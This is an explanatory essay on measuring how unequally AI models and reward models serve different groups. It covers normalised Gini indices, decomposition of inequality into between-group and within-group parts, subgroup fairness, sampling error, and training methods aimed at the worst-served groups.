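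The argument for normalising starts with the most unequal distributions. Suppose 10 people out of 100 have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, and then 10 more people rise to 1. Permanyer and colleagues say inequality hasn't changed, because in both cases nobody can make the distribution more unequal by moving points from a worse-off person to a better-off one. We might instead say that inequality has fallen, because the top group is less exclusive, or that it has risen, because the people left at the bottom are more isolated. Permanyer and colleagues add that we treat all perfectly equal distributions alike whatever their mean, so we can do the same for maximally unequal ones. They borrow an analogy from Larry Temkin, who wrote that two judges who took bribes in every case they tried might be equally corrupt, even if one tried fewer cases.

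They tested normalisation on child survival data from 201 countries. The average share of children who lived to age five rose from 0.80 in 1950 to 0.97 in 2015. The standard deviation between countries fell throughout, as did the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). But the normalised standard deviation stayed roughly level until about 1990, because the standard deviation and its maximum possible value fell at about the same rate. Only then did it decline. Similarly, G* was about 0.45 for CLIP and 0.46 for PickScore, so the extra training made almost no difference to inequality as a share of the maximum.

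Erreygers and Van Ourti (2010), in *Measuring Socioeconomic Inequality in Health, Health Care and Health Financing*, find it hard to justify dividing by μ(1 − μ), because the index can then rise when everyone gains the same amount. They prefer an absolute index. If three people go from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the index rises from 0.19 to 0.28. This happens whenever everyone gains equally and the mean is already above 0.5. Moving from Y to Z also gives everyone the same gain, and G* rises from 0.07 to 0.37.

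Permanyer and colleagues could reply that little inequality is possible in Z, and that Z has more than a third of it. That reply is weaker for alignment scores, because noise in people's choices often leaves us unsure of the exact ceiling. Near the ceiling, a small mistake about the maximum can change G* and the shortfall Gini more than a real difference between models does. If the highest achievable score were 0.99 instead of 1, Z's G* would be 0.51 and its shortfall Gini would be 0.49, while its absolute Gini would remain 0.013.

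### When an index improves because people lose

A developer who replaced Z with Y would lower everyone's score by 0.20, but G* would fall from 0.37 to 0.07. In the usual case of levelling down, only the people served best lose. If X scored 0.80 for A instead of 0.90, nobody would be better off, but every version of the Gini would improve:

| | Absolute Gini | Attainment Gini | Shortfall Gini | G* |
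|---|---|---|---|---|
| X as it is | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| X with A at 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Contoyannis and colleagues cite a study of childhood obesity that had the same problem. Its researchers calculated how much obesity would have to move from the poorest half of the population to the richest half to make the two halves equal, then added that reducing obesity overall would obviously be better.

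One remedy is to combine the index with the mean, using the formula

S = μ(1 − λG),

where G is the attainment Gini and λ sets the strength of the penalty for inequality. At λ = 0, S is the mean. At λ = 1, it is the rank-weighted rule that corresponds to the ordinary Gini.

Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, gives an example that shows why an explicit formula helps. Two people can have scores of (5, 9), (6, 6) or (6, 7). Someone might prefer (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and the first has the higher total, but these preferences form a circle. With λ = 1.5, S is 5.5 for (5, 9), 6 for (6, 6) and 6.125 for (6, 7), so (6, 7) ranks first and there is no circle. With λ = 3, S for (6, 7) falls to 5.75, below the 6 for (6, 6), so a penalty this strong rewards levelling down, which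 here means lowering one person's score from 7 to 6 without raising the other's.

We can find the limit on λ by raising the best-served person's score by a small amount δ in a population of n people. The mean rises by δ/n. The gaps between this person and the n − 1 others also grow by δ each. The absolute Gini, μG, is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people divided by n², so it rises by (n − 1)δ/n². Since S = μ − λμG, the change in S is

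δ/n − λ(n − 1)δ/n² = (δ/n) × [1 − λ(n − 1)/n].

This is positive when λ is below n/(n − 1), zero when λ equals it, and negative when λ is above it. A developer who doesn't want to penalise the best-served person's gain should therefore keep λ at or below n/(n − 1). Within that limit, no one else's gain is penalised either, because raising any other person's score adds less to inequality. The limit is 2 for two people and about 1.01 for 100 people. It approaches 1 as the population grows but always stays above 1, so λ = 1 is within the limit for a population of any size.

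In the example, Y has a higher S than X whenever λ is above about 0.54, so any λ between about 0.54 and 1.01 ranks Y first without penalising anyone's gain. A developer who checks only gains shared by a whole group can miss that the penalty is too strong. If every member of A gains the same amount under X, S rises for any λ below 5, so the developer might choose λ = 3. S would then fall if only a single member of A gained.

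The limit applies only when G is the attainment Gini. If we use the shortfall Gini in the same formula with λ = 1, Y scores 0.72 and Z scores 0.62, although Z is better for everyone. Using G* also ranks Y first. Developers who work with errors should instead multiply the mean shortfall by 1 + λ times the shortfall Gini, and prefer the lowest result. This product equals 1 − S, so it produces the same ranking as S. For X at λ = 1, the product is 0.20 × 1.40 = 0.28, and S is 0.72.

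### What to report near a ceiling

A careful report would state the mean, the absolute gap in points, and whether any relative index uses attainments or shortfalls. For Z, it could give a mean of 0.964, a gap of 0.08 between the groups, an attainment Gini of 0.013 and a shortfall Gini of 0.36. With the same figures for Y, readers could see that everyone does better under Z, that the gap is unchanged, and that errors fall more heavily on B in relative terms. Kjellsson and colleagues show how to plot all three kinds of measure on one graph.

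If the report includes a normalised index, it should also state the limits of the scale and explain how the developer chose them. Health researchers often omit this context. In a review of studies from 2015 to 2017, Contoyannis and colleagues found 40 that used health measures with upper and lower limits, but only two compared their results with the lowest and highest values the index could take.

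## Individuals, broad groups or subgroups: where the disparity lies and how sure one can be

So far, every member of group B has scored 0.40 under model X. Now suppose that 0.40 is only an average, with ten members at 0.70 and the other ten at 0.10. The group averages don't reveal this split, and the population mean is still 0.80 and the gap between A and B still 0.50. But X's geometric mean falls from 0.765 to 0.705, below Y's 0.763, so ranking by geometric mean now puts Y first. Switching to Y would also benefit only ten members of B instead of all twenty. Those ten would gain 0.60 each, and the other ten would gain nothing.

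### Splitting inequality into two parts

The generalized entropy index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. To get the between-group part, we replace everyone's score with their group's average and calculate the index as usual. To get the within-group part, we calculate the index inside each group, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. The weight of group g is

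(n_g / N) × (μ_g / μ)^α,

where n_g is the number of people in the group, N is the whole population, and μ_g and μ are their mean scores. For model X with α = 2:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | Index with A at 0.90 and B at 0.40 | 0.0313 |
| Within A | Everyone scores 0.90 | 0 |
| Within B | 0.20 × (0.40/0.80)² × 0.281 | 0.0141 |
| Total | Index for all 100 scores | 0.0453 |

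The parts add up to the total apart from rounding. About 69% of the inequality is between A and B, and the rest is among the members of B. The Gini coefficient doesn't generally split this way.

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) brought this method into machine learning to compare classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. Each person gets a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for a favourable decision they didn't deserve, and 0 for an unfavourable one they didn't deserve. In the paper's example of ten people in three groups, one classifier has an index of 0.2, but only 0.025 of that is between the groups, so comparing only group averages would miss seven-eighths of the inequality.

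Narrowing the gap between groups can increase total inequality. Suppose a developer changes X so that the ten people in B at 0.70 rise to 1.00 and the ten at 0.10, who were already the worst served, fall to 0. B's average rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the between-group part falls from 0.0313 to 0.0190, but the total rises from 0.0453 to 0.0562. In tests on census and criminal-justice data, Speicher and colleagues found that training methods designed to equalise groups could raise inequality within them enough to increase the total.

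### The split depends on how we draw the groups

If we treat the ten people at 0.70 and the ten at 0.10 as separate groups, the whole 0.0453 counts as inequality between groups, although nobody's score has changed. Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing groups further never reduces the between-group part. If each person is a group of one, all inequality is between groups.

The share of inequality that lies between groups tends to rise with the number of groups, even when the groups are meaningless. With α = 2, sorting 100 people at random into two equal groups would put about 1% of the inequality between groups on average, while sorting them into 20 groups of five would put 19% there. A developer who reports that a third of the inequality lies between groups therefore needs to say which groups they used and how many.

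Whether the inequality appears to be mostly between A and B or mostly within B also depends on α. At α = 2, B's weight is only 0.05 because its mean is low, so inequality among B's members adds little to the index. At α = 0, each group's weight is its share of the population, which is 0.20 for B. The total is then 0.127, of which 65% is within B and 35% is between the groups.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, found both effects in recommender systems. They measured how evenly the systems show users the products of different providers, such as game publishers and breweries. They tested eight methods for making exposure fairer on three datasets, and used two ways of dividing the providers into three groups. On data from the games platform Steam, most of the inequality was within groups when they grouped publishers by how many games each supplied.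 Grouping the same publishers by how much people had played their games usually put a much larger share between groups. The shares also changed with α, sometimes rising and then falling.

The between-group part also depends on group size. If B had only two members, both at 0.40, and the other 98 people scored 0.90, it would be 0.003 instead of 0.031. A model can serve a very small group very badly with little effect on the index, so a developer should publish each group's score alongside it.

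### When every broad group looks equal

Averages for broad groups can match perfectly while some of their members do badly. Suppose a population has equal numbers of younger and older people, half of each living in cities and half in the country, and a model gives them these scores:

| | City | Country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Older | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

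A report by age alone or by place alone would show no gap. With α = 2, the index is 0.074. All of this inequality is within groups if we divide people by either attribute alone, and all of it is between groups if we use the four subgroups.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues call this problem fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). It can arise without anyone drawing the groups in bad faith. In their example, a classifier gives a favourable label only to black men and white women. Men and women each get it half the time, and so do black and white people, but black women never do. The paper also reports similar violations from standard training methods on real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later tests found that common fairness methods often met their targets for broad groups but left substantial gaps for subgroups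 defined by two or more attributes.

Subgroups can be checked as a remedy, but ten yes-or-no attributes are enough to divide people into 1,024 of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, even when simple rules define the subgroups, though ordinary learning algorithms can often do it in practice. Their method is a game in which one program trains a classifier while another searches for the subgroup that the classifier treats most unfairly. On a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, this method produced classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a large class of subgroups.

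They measure a violation by multiplying a subgroup's gap from the overall rate by its share of the population. With X's scores, B as a whole has a violation of 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, and the ten people at 0.10 have one of 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. Weighting by size makes the measure easier to estimate, because a gap in a tiny subgroup can't count for much. It also gives the ten people a smaller violation than B, the group they belong to, even though they are served much worse than B as a whole.

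No system can pass a test on every possible subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, we could always define a subgroup as the people a classifier got wrong. The ten people at 0.10 are informative as a subgroup only if they share something other than their scores, such as being the older members of B. Otherwise, we have learned only that some people score low.

### Age, ethnicity and politics in HUMAINE

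HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 language models by Petrova and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence on how preferences differ between broad groups. The researchers recruited its 23,404 participants separately from 22 groups, or strata. The United States and Britain each had three age strata and four ethnic strata, and there were three political strata in the United States and five in Britain. A person could belong to several strata. Participants chose their own topic, sent at least three messages to the two models they were comparing, and judged them overall and on four narrower questions, such as how well each reasoned. Each stratum produced 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons.

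The researchers fitted a single statistical model to all the data. It gives each language model i a strength for each participant:

strength = θ_i + (u_age + u_ethnicity + u_politics) / √3.

Here θ_i is the model's general strength, and each u is an adjustment for one of the participant's groups. Strengths predict choices much as rewards do in the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting also estimates how much the adjustments vary, and shrinks them towards zero when the data show little variation. For the overall ranking, the researchers applied census weights to the adjustments.

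Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The ranks of other models depended more on who was judging. A model's rank within a demographic group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups in Britain. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

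A shift of 2.8 places may mean less than it seems. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in strength, or chance alone, could move one of them several places. Comparing age with the other attributes is more informative, because all the strata had broadly similar amounts of data.

HUMAINE can't reveal fairness gerrymandering, because its statistical model adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. In the example of younger and older people in the city and the country, every adjustment would be zero, so such a model would predict 0.65 for everybody. Adding up adjustments is sensible because it requires less data. The attributes combine into 36 subgroups in the United States and 60 in Britain, with an average of about 244 participants in each, fewer than the 378 possible pairs of models. But the resulting estimate of how older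 Hispanic Republicans judge a model is only the sum of three averages.

Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. Their conclusion that unrepresentative samples hide important differences is also an argument for buying Prolific's services. They have released the dataset, so other researchers can check the conclusion.

### Opinions by region, ideology and income

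HUMAINE covers two countries, while Kambhatla and colleagues used surveys from many more. The table gives scores out of 100 for how well models' answers matched those of some of the groups when the prompt didn't mention any group. The averages are for five models released in 2024.

| Group | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.2 | Average of five | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 85.5 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 81.1 |
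| South America | 88.9 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Northern Europe | 82.8 | 94.7 | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Western Europe | 83.2 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Very conservative (US) | 85.1 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Moderate (US) | 92.3 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| Very liberal (US) | 87.8 | 86.5 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| Low income | 77.4 | 66.8 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| Middle income | 75.2 | 64.7 | 74.6 | 81.0 |
| High income | 77.1 | 66.0 | 76.2 | 83.3 |

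Averaged across models, alignment is nearly 17 points higher for Western Europe than for Central Africa. Some of that gap comes from one small model, OLMo 2, which scored only 38.0 for Central Africa. Without it the gap is about 12 points. The regions with the worst fit also vary by model. Llama fits Northern Europe far better than South America, while Claude does the reverse, so the regional averages describe neither model well. Differences by income are only about two points. In the United States, the fit is best for moderates and liberals and worst for people who call themselves very conservative.

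The last column shows scores after a statistical correction that the researchers fitted to pooled survey answers from all groups. The correction raised scores most where they had been low, and slightly lowered them for Northern Europe and for Australia and New Zealand. The range across the 18 regions fell from about 17 points to about 8.

These figures are rough. Kambhatla and colleagues had only four to six test examples per group, and found few significant differences between a group's scores before and after the correction. They also looked at one attribute at a time, so the results don't include combined groups such as very conservative people on low incomes.

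### Who gets protection

A model can also affect people when others use it to write about them. In *Safety Is Not Universal* (January 2026), Brito, Rios and colleagues tested whether 14 models protect different communities equally. They sent about 44,000 requests for hateful text about 16 communities, in English and Portuguese, and recorded how often each model avoided producing it. Within a single model, this rate differed by up to 42 percentage points between communities. The table shows how many percentage points the average rate for some of the communities was above or below the overall average.

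| Community | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

Larger models often had wider differences between communities. From the Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to the one with 32 billion, the overall protection rate rose from 2% to 16%, and the standard deviation across communities rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. The larger model protected black people 31% of the time, but people with mental disabilities only 7% of the time and people with physical disabilities only 8%.

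Brito and colleagues describe this as larger models magnifying bias. But the small model was nearly equal because it protected almost nobody. Its rates were all so close to 2% that even people with disabilities must have gained from the move to the larger model. On these figures, a prioritarian would prefer the large model, although a developer who cared only about equality would choose the small one. Size doesn't fully explain the differences. The smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters, had an overall rate of 36%, well above the large Qwen model's, and a slightly smaller standard deviation.

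With about 2,000 requests per community in each language, the 95% intervals for individual models and communities were at most 2.5 points either way, so chance can't explain gaps this large. However, AI judges classified the responses, and their majority verdict agreed with human experts about 90% of the time. The study also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused to discuss a community at all would have looked perfectly safe for that community. Finally, the researchers treated each community as uniform, and acknowledge that this leaves out compounded biases, such as those black women face.

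### How much inequality luck can produce

Suppose a reward model predicts everyone's choices with a true accuracy of 65%, and each person provides 20 comparisons. Some people's observed accuracy will be higher than others' by luck. The standard deviation will be

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 0.107,

or 10.7 percentage points, and the Gini will be about 0.09, although the true Gini is 0.

In the image dataset that Gowaikar and colleagues studied, PickScore's accuracy varied between regular users with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. This variation included both luck and genuine differences. Variances from independent sources add, so we can subtract the part due to luck: √(18.5² − 10.7²) ≈ 15. These users gave more than 20 comparisons each, so luck contributed less than this calculation assumes, and the genuine standard deviation was probably at least 15 points. Most of the inequality was therefore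 real, though smaller than the raw figures suggested.

Luck also distorts how inequality is split into differences within groups and differences between them. In a large group, good and bad luck cancel out, so the group's average is nearly right. Almost all of the spurious inequality appears within groups, which makes differences between groups look less important than they are. In small groups, luck doesn't fully cancel out, and some of it appears as false differences between groups.

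Recruiting more people doesn't remove the measurement error in each person's score. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, prove that the index for a sample gets close to its true value when the sample is large enough. But they calculate each person's benefit from a single decision and its correct answer, so the benefit contains no measurement error. When we have to estimate each person's score from a few choices, we need more choices from each person or a way to correct for the error.

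### Putting intervals on small groups

An interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If a model correctly predicts 13 of someone's 20 choices, a standard 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 43% to 82%, which is too wide to tell whether the person is well or badly served.

For a group's average, the number of people usually matters more than the number of comparisons. Suppose 50 people give 20 comparisons each, and their observed accuracies have a standard deviation of 18.5 points. Treating the 1,000 comparisons as unrelated would give a margin of about 3 points either way. The correct margin is about 5, because comparisons from the same person tend to have similar results.

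The bootstrap is a common way to calculate such margins. We draw a new sample of the same size from the people we have, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. We do this thousands of times to see how much the average varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that this is unreliable for extremely small samples. For instance, if a model predicts all five of someone's choices, every new sample of those choices also shows 100%, so the interval has zero width.

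Bayesian methods avoid this by starting from a range of plausible values and updating it with the data. If we first treat every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, five correct predictions out of five give an interval from about 54% to just under 100%. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) compared the two approaches on artificial data with six subgroups, one of which made up 5% of the records. The Bayesian estimate of the disparity was more accurate at every sample size tested.

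When intervals are wide, the lack of a significant gap is not good evidence that groups are treated equally. A test on a small subgroup will often find no significant gap because it has too little data to detect one. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a language model can replace a human annotator, puts the burden of proof on the model. For each item, it draws a few human labels, replaces one with the model's, and checks how well the labels still agree. The model passes only if the data show that disagreement rises by less than a set margin, usually 10%, so it fails when there is too little data.

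A model can pass this test on all annotators together and still be poorly aligned with a smaller group, because most of the labels come from other people. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately in each group whose perspective matters. A failure in a small group may mean that the model fits the group badly or that there are too few labels. Either way, the developer has no grounds to claim that the model serves the group well.

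### Borrowing information from other groups

Partial pooling makes noisy estimates more reliable by moving them towards the average. The less data we have about a person or group, the further we move the estimate:

estimate = w × observed score + (1 − w) × average,

where w is the genuine variance divided by the sum of the genuine variance and the variance due to luck. With standard deviations of 15 and 10.7 points, w is about 0.66. If the average is 65% and someone's observed accuracy from 20 comparisons is 35%, the estimate is about 45%. With the same result from 100 comparisons, w would be about 0.91 and the estimate about 38%.

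HUMAINE uses partial pooling for its group adjustments. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) found that a model of this type measured disparities between subgroups more reliably than raw rates did when some subgroups had little data. Herlihy and Dudík (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, report a similar gain. Their method estimates each subgroup's result from its attributes, so data about older people in cities also inform the estimate for older people in rural areas. They then test how well this simpler structure fits the data. If it fits badly, the attributes may have combined effects that their separate effects can't explain. Such a test could help researchers look for intersections that HUMAINE's adjustments miss.

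Partial pooling can hide the people with the lowest scores, who are the ones we most want to find. A small subgroup whose true score is 0.10 will get a higher estimate, because most other people score well. We also shouldn't calculate an inequality index from the adjusted scores, because they understate how much people differ. In the PickScore example, the raw accuracies have a standard deviation of 18.5 points and the true standard deviation is about 15, but the adjusted accuracies would have a standard deviation of only about 12. It is better to report the statistical model's direct estimate of the true spread.

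### False alarms

If we test 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level and none of them is really different, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different, assuming the tests are independent. With the 96 subgroups that HUMAINE's attributes define, we would expect about five false positives.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Kambhatla and colleagues used it for their comparisons. With 96 tests, a gap has to be almost 1.8 times as large to count as significant, so detecting the same gap takes about three times as much data. Researchers can reduce the extra data needed by choosing a short list of subgroups before they see the results and treating anything else they find as a lead to check on new data.

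The measured gap between the best-served and worst-served groups has a similar problem, because it grows with the number of groups even if all of them are served equally well. The table assumes 1,000 people split into groups of equal size, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points in individual accuracy.

| Groups | People in each | 95% margin for one group | Expected gap between best and worst if groups don't really differ |
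|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | ±1.6 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 100 | ±3.7 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 20 | ±8.7 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 10 | ±13 points | 29 points |

With 100 groups, a headline gap of 29 points would be no evidence of a disparity, because luck alone could produce it. But in the study of protection from hateful text, luck alone would produce a gap of only about 4 points on average between the best-protected and worst-protected of the 13 communities in the English data. The gaps the researchers found were far larger.

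### How small a group to report

Many researchers set a minimum cell size, the smallest number of people for which they will publish a result. For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 marketing professionals to judge models' ideas. They published country rankings only for Australia, Britain and the United States because the other samples were too small. Even the best model overall would beat the worst only about 61% of the time, so they advise caution about rankings within subgroups.

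Merging small groups is another option, but it can hide disparities that a report should show. Li and colleagues combined 52 small Steam publishers, which supplied 27% of the games, into a single provider. They acknowledge that this may conceal differences among those publishers and change which method looks fairest. A developer who has too little data about a group should say so instead of adding its members to a larger group and reporting the average.

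Collecting more data from small groups is better than either, although it costs money. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) recommends collecting more human labels from the people whose judgements a language model predicts worst. The study grouped people by gender, age and education separately, and notes that combining these would need a larger budget. It also warns that poor predictions for a group may mean its members disagree with each other, in which case dividing the group further might help but collecting more labels from it might not.

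The right minimum group size depends on how large a gap a developer wants to detect. Detecting a 3-point gap between two groups would take several hundred people in each. The ten members of B at 0.10 are 60 points below the other ten, so even a margin of 13 points for each group would show the difference. A developer who withheld every result based on fewer than 50 people would report at most B's average and miss the ten people with low scores. Publishing the small group's result with its interval would reveal the problem without overstating the result's precision.

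## What it costs others to serve the worst-served better

If X and Y are the only models available, serving B better means serving A worse. But a developer who keeps training might find a model that scores 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B, and then nobody would be worse off.

Researchers disagree about how often developers can help the worst-served group without making others worse off. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes a trade-off in existing methods. Training on the average of all groups' rewards leaves the worst-served group behind, while training on the lowest group's reward helps that group but lowers the average. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should instead look for Pareto improvements, which would help minority groups without making any other group worse off.

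Whether raising B's score lowers A's depends largely on why B's score is low. The model may have learned too little about what B wants, perhaps because B supplied few labels. Better training could then raise B's score without lowering A's. Or the two groups may want incompatible things from the same output. If a city publishes one AI-written leaflet, and A wants it formal while B wants it casual, more training won't satisfy both.

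In economics, the Pareto frontier is the set of options for which no Pareto improvement is possible. A model below the frontier can get better for somebody without getting worse for anyone. Once a model is on the frontier, any gain for B makes it worse for somebody else.

### Training for the worst-served group

Much of this work began with two methods from 2024. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, fits a separate reward model for each group and applies maximin to groups by using the reward of whichever group is doing worst at each training step. Group robust preference optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, adapts DPO, which needs no reward model, and adjusts each group's weight according to how badly the model fits that group's choices.

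Srewa and colleagues object that a method that follows only the worst-served group throws away what the other groups' judgements could teach the model. Their own method, APPA, gives every group some weight at every step. It keeps a running average h_g of each group's past scores and sets the group's weight in proportion to

e^((1 − h_g) / 0.1).

If A had scored 0.80 and B 0.60, B would get 88% of the weight. With X's scores of 0.90 and 0.40, B would get 99.3%, so APPA would be almost the same as maximin. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, APPA switches to a plain average. Y's gap of 0.08 would be small enough for that if it were the same on every question. A group's size does not affect its weight.

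They tested APPA on three small language models, using a survey of many countries and another of demographic groups in the United States. In one task, the model ranks the possible answers to a question by popularity. Every group scores the same ranking from 0 to 1, so groups with different opinions can't all be fully satisfied. The table shows the results for the international survey. Each cell gives the mean score over countries, followed by the score of the worst-served country.

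| Model | Training on the average | Training on the lowest reward | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6 billion) | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |

With Gemma, the worst-served country scored 28% higher under APPA than under averaging. APPA also had the highest mean in every row, which is surprising because no method could produce a higher mean than training on the average if that training worked perfectly. Training on the average must have stopped short of the best model, or its gains didn't carry over to the new questions in the test. Training on the lowest reward also didn't produce the highest score for the worst-served country. This may be partly because it takes the lowest reward for each answer separately, while the table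 reports the country with the lowest average over all answers.

The models that APPA improved on were therefore below the frontier. The experiment is good evidence that better learning can help everyone, but it doesn't show that the countries' opinions are compatible. There was sometimes a trade-off on the American survey. When Gemma ranked answers there, averaging gave a higher mean than APPA (0.518 against 0.503) but a slightly lower score for the worst-served group (0.309 against 0.315).

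Srewa and colleagues trained and tested with a separate model's predictions of how each group would respond to the survey questions, and no people judged the answers. When the models predicted the full distribution of answers to the international survey, the fairness index for all three was exactly 0.0300 lower under averaging than under training on the lowest reward. That identical gap looks more like an artefact of the calculation than a measurement, so the scores themselves are better evidence than the index.

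### A specialist for each group

A personalised model can avoid some conflicts, because people who want different answers can each get their own. A personalised reward model scores a response for a particular user, based on an identifier for that user, their past choices or both. Zhao and colleagues found that such models still predict people with unusual tastes less accurately, since most of the training data come from people with common tastes. Their method, PAFO, has three steps:

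1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's data. It learns mainly what the majority prefers.
2. For each minority group, copy this model and train the copy further on that group's data alone. The result is a specialist in the group's preferences.
3. Train one final model to imitate the specialists. For each comparison, it learns to reproduce the gap in reward that the specialist for that user's group gives to the two responses. It also continues to learn from the users' actual choices.

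Distillation trains one model to imitate others. Here it lets the developer use a single model for everybody, so the developer needs to know people's groups only during training.

All the users in the experiments were simulated. The first dataset, Personal-LLM, had 100 users whose tastes were mixtures of ten existing reward models. The minority were the 15 users whose choices least matched those of the others. The second, DSP, had 500 users who each preferred one of five styles. Of these users, 60% preferred academic style, 25% preferred business style, and 5% preferred each of the three minority styles, which included literary style. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

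| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised model | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Personalised, with extra weight for the minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Trained further on minority data only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

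Compared with the ordinary reward model, PAFO raised minority accuracy by 18 points on Personal-LLM and by 43 points on DSP. Majority accuracy rose by 3 points on Personal-LLM and stayed level on DSP. Most of the minority's gain came from personalisation, though, and PAFO added only about 5 points to the personalised model's accuracy. The Personal-LLM minority had 300 test comparisons, so PAFO's added gain there amounts to 14 more correct predictions, and chance could explain part of it. The similar gain on DSP is more convincing because DSP had five times as many minority users.

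The ordinary model did worse than random guessing for DSP's minorities because it had to rank the five styles the same way for everyone. If it ranked them by popularity, it would correctly predict every choice by users who prefer academic style. The three minority styles would come last, ranked above two, one and none of their four alternatives, so accuracy for minority users would average 25%. A different shared ranking could improve accuracy for some users only by reducing it for others. The personalised model removed this conflict by giving each user a separate ranking. But two other personalised methods left minority accuracy at 31% and 34%, so a model also needs to make good use of what it knows about each user.

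Giving the minority extra weight helped both groups on Personal-LLM, but on DSP the minority gained 3 points and the majority lost 2. Because the majority was 85% of DSP users, its total loss was about 3.7 times the minority's total gain. In the two-model example, A's total loss from switching to Y is only 1.6 times B's gain. Zhao and colleagues tried only small weights, from 1.1 to 1.3, and reported the one that best preserved the majority's accuracy while still improving fairness. Larger weights might have hurt the majority more.

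Further training on minority data alone raised accuracy for minority users to 86.7% on Personal-LLM and 82.7% on DSP, well above PAFO, but made predictions for the majority much worse. The groups' different preferences don't make this trade-off unavoidable, since a personalised model can score the same response differently for different users. A better method might bring every group closer to the accuracy of a model trained specifically for that group.

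The original problem would barely have shown up in an inequality index. The ordinary model's Gini on Personal-LLM was only 0.10, although its accuracy was 31 points lower for the minority. Because the minority was 15% of users, that gap would by itself produce a Gini of about 0.05. The ceiling on accuracy also keeps the index low, because the Gini can't exceed 0.17 when the mean is 83%. PAFO reduced the Gini to 0.07, but inequality hardly changed as a share of the maximum possible at each mean (0.61 before and 0.62 after).

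### Choosing whose preferences to ask about

Developers can also help badly served people by collecting more labels from them, but on a fixed budget this leaves fewer labels for others. WAPA, Ding and colleagues' method for allocating human labels, makes this choice explicit. Each person has a supervision score U_i, which measures how accurate their labels are. A human label counts as perfect. Where there is no human label, WAPA uses an AI model's guess, which loses points according to its squared error.

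WAPA selects labels one at a time. Each time, it picks the one expected to add most to

Σ w_i (U_i + 0.5)^ρ / ρ.

The weights w_i favour a designated group, and ρ controls inequality aversion, much as p does in a power mean. Inequality aversion is zero at ρ = 1 and grows as ρ falls.

Ding and colleagues tested these settings on four collections of synthetic personas, written descriptions of imaginary people with artificial preferences. They chose a random tenth of the personas as the designated group and had enough human labels for 20% of comparisons. Doubling the group's weight, with ρ = 1, raised its supervision score by 9 to 10 points, and the group received more than a third of the labels. The mean over all personas fell by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which implies that personas outside the group lost an average of about 1.6 to 2 points. The mean for the lowest-scoring tenth fell by 1 to 2 points.

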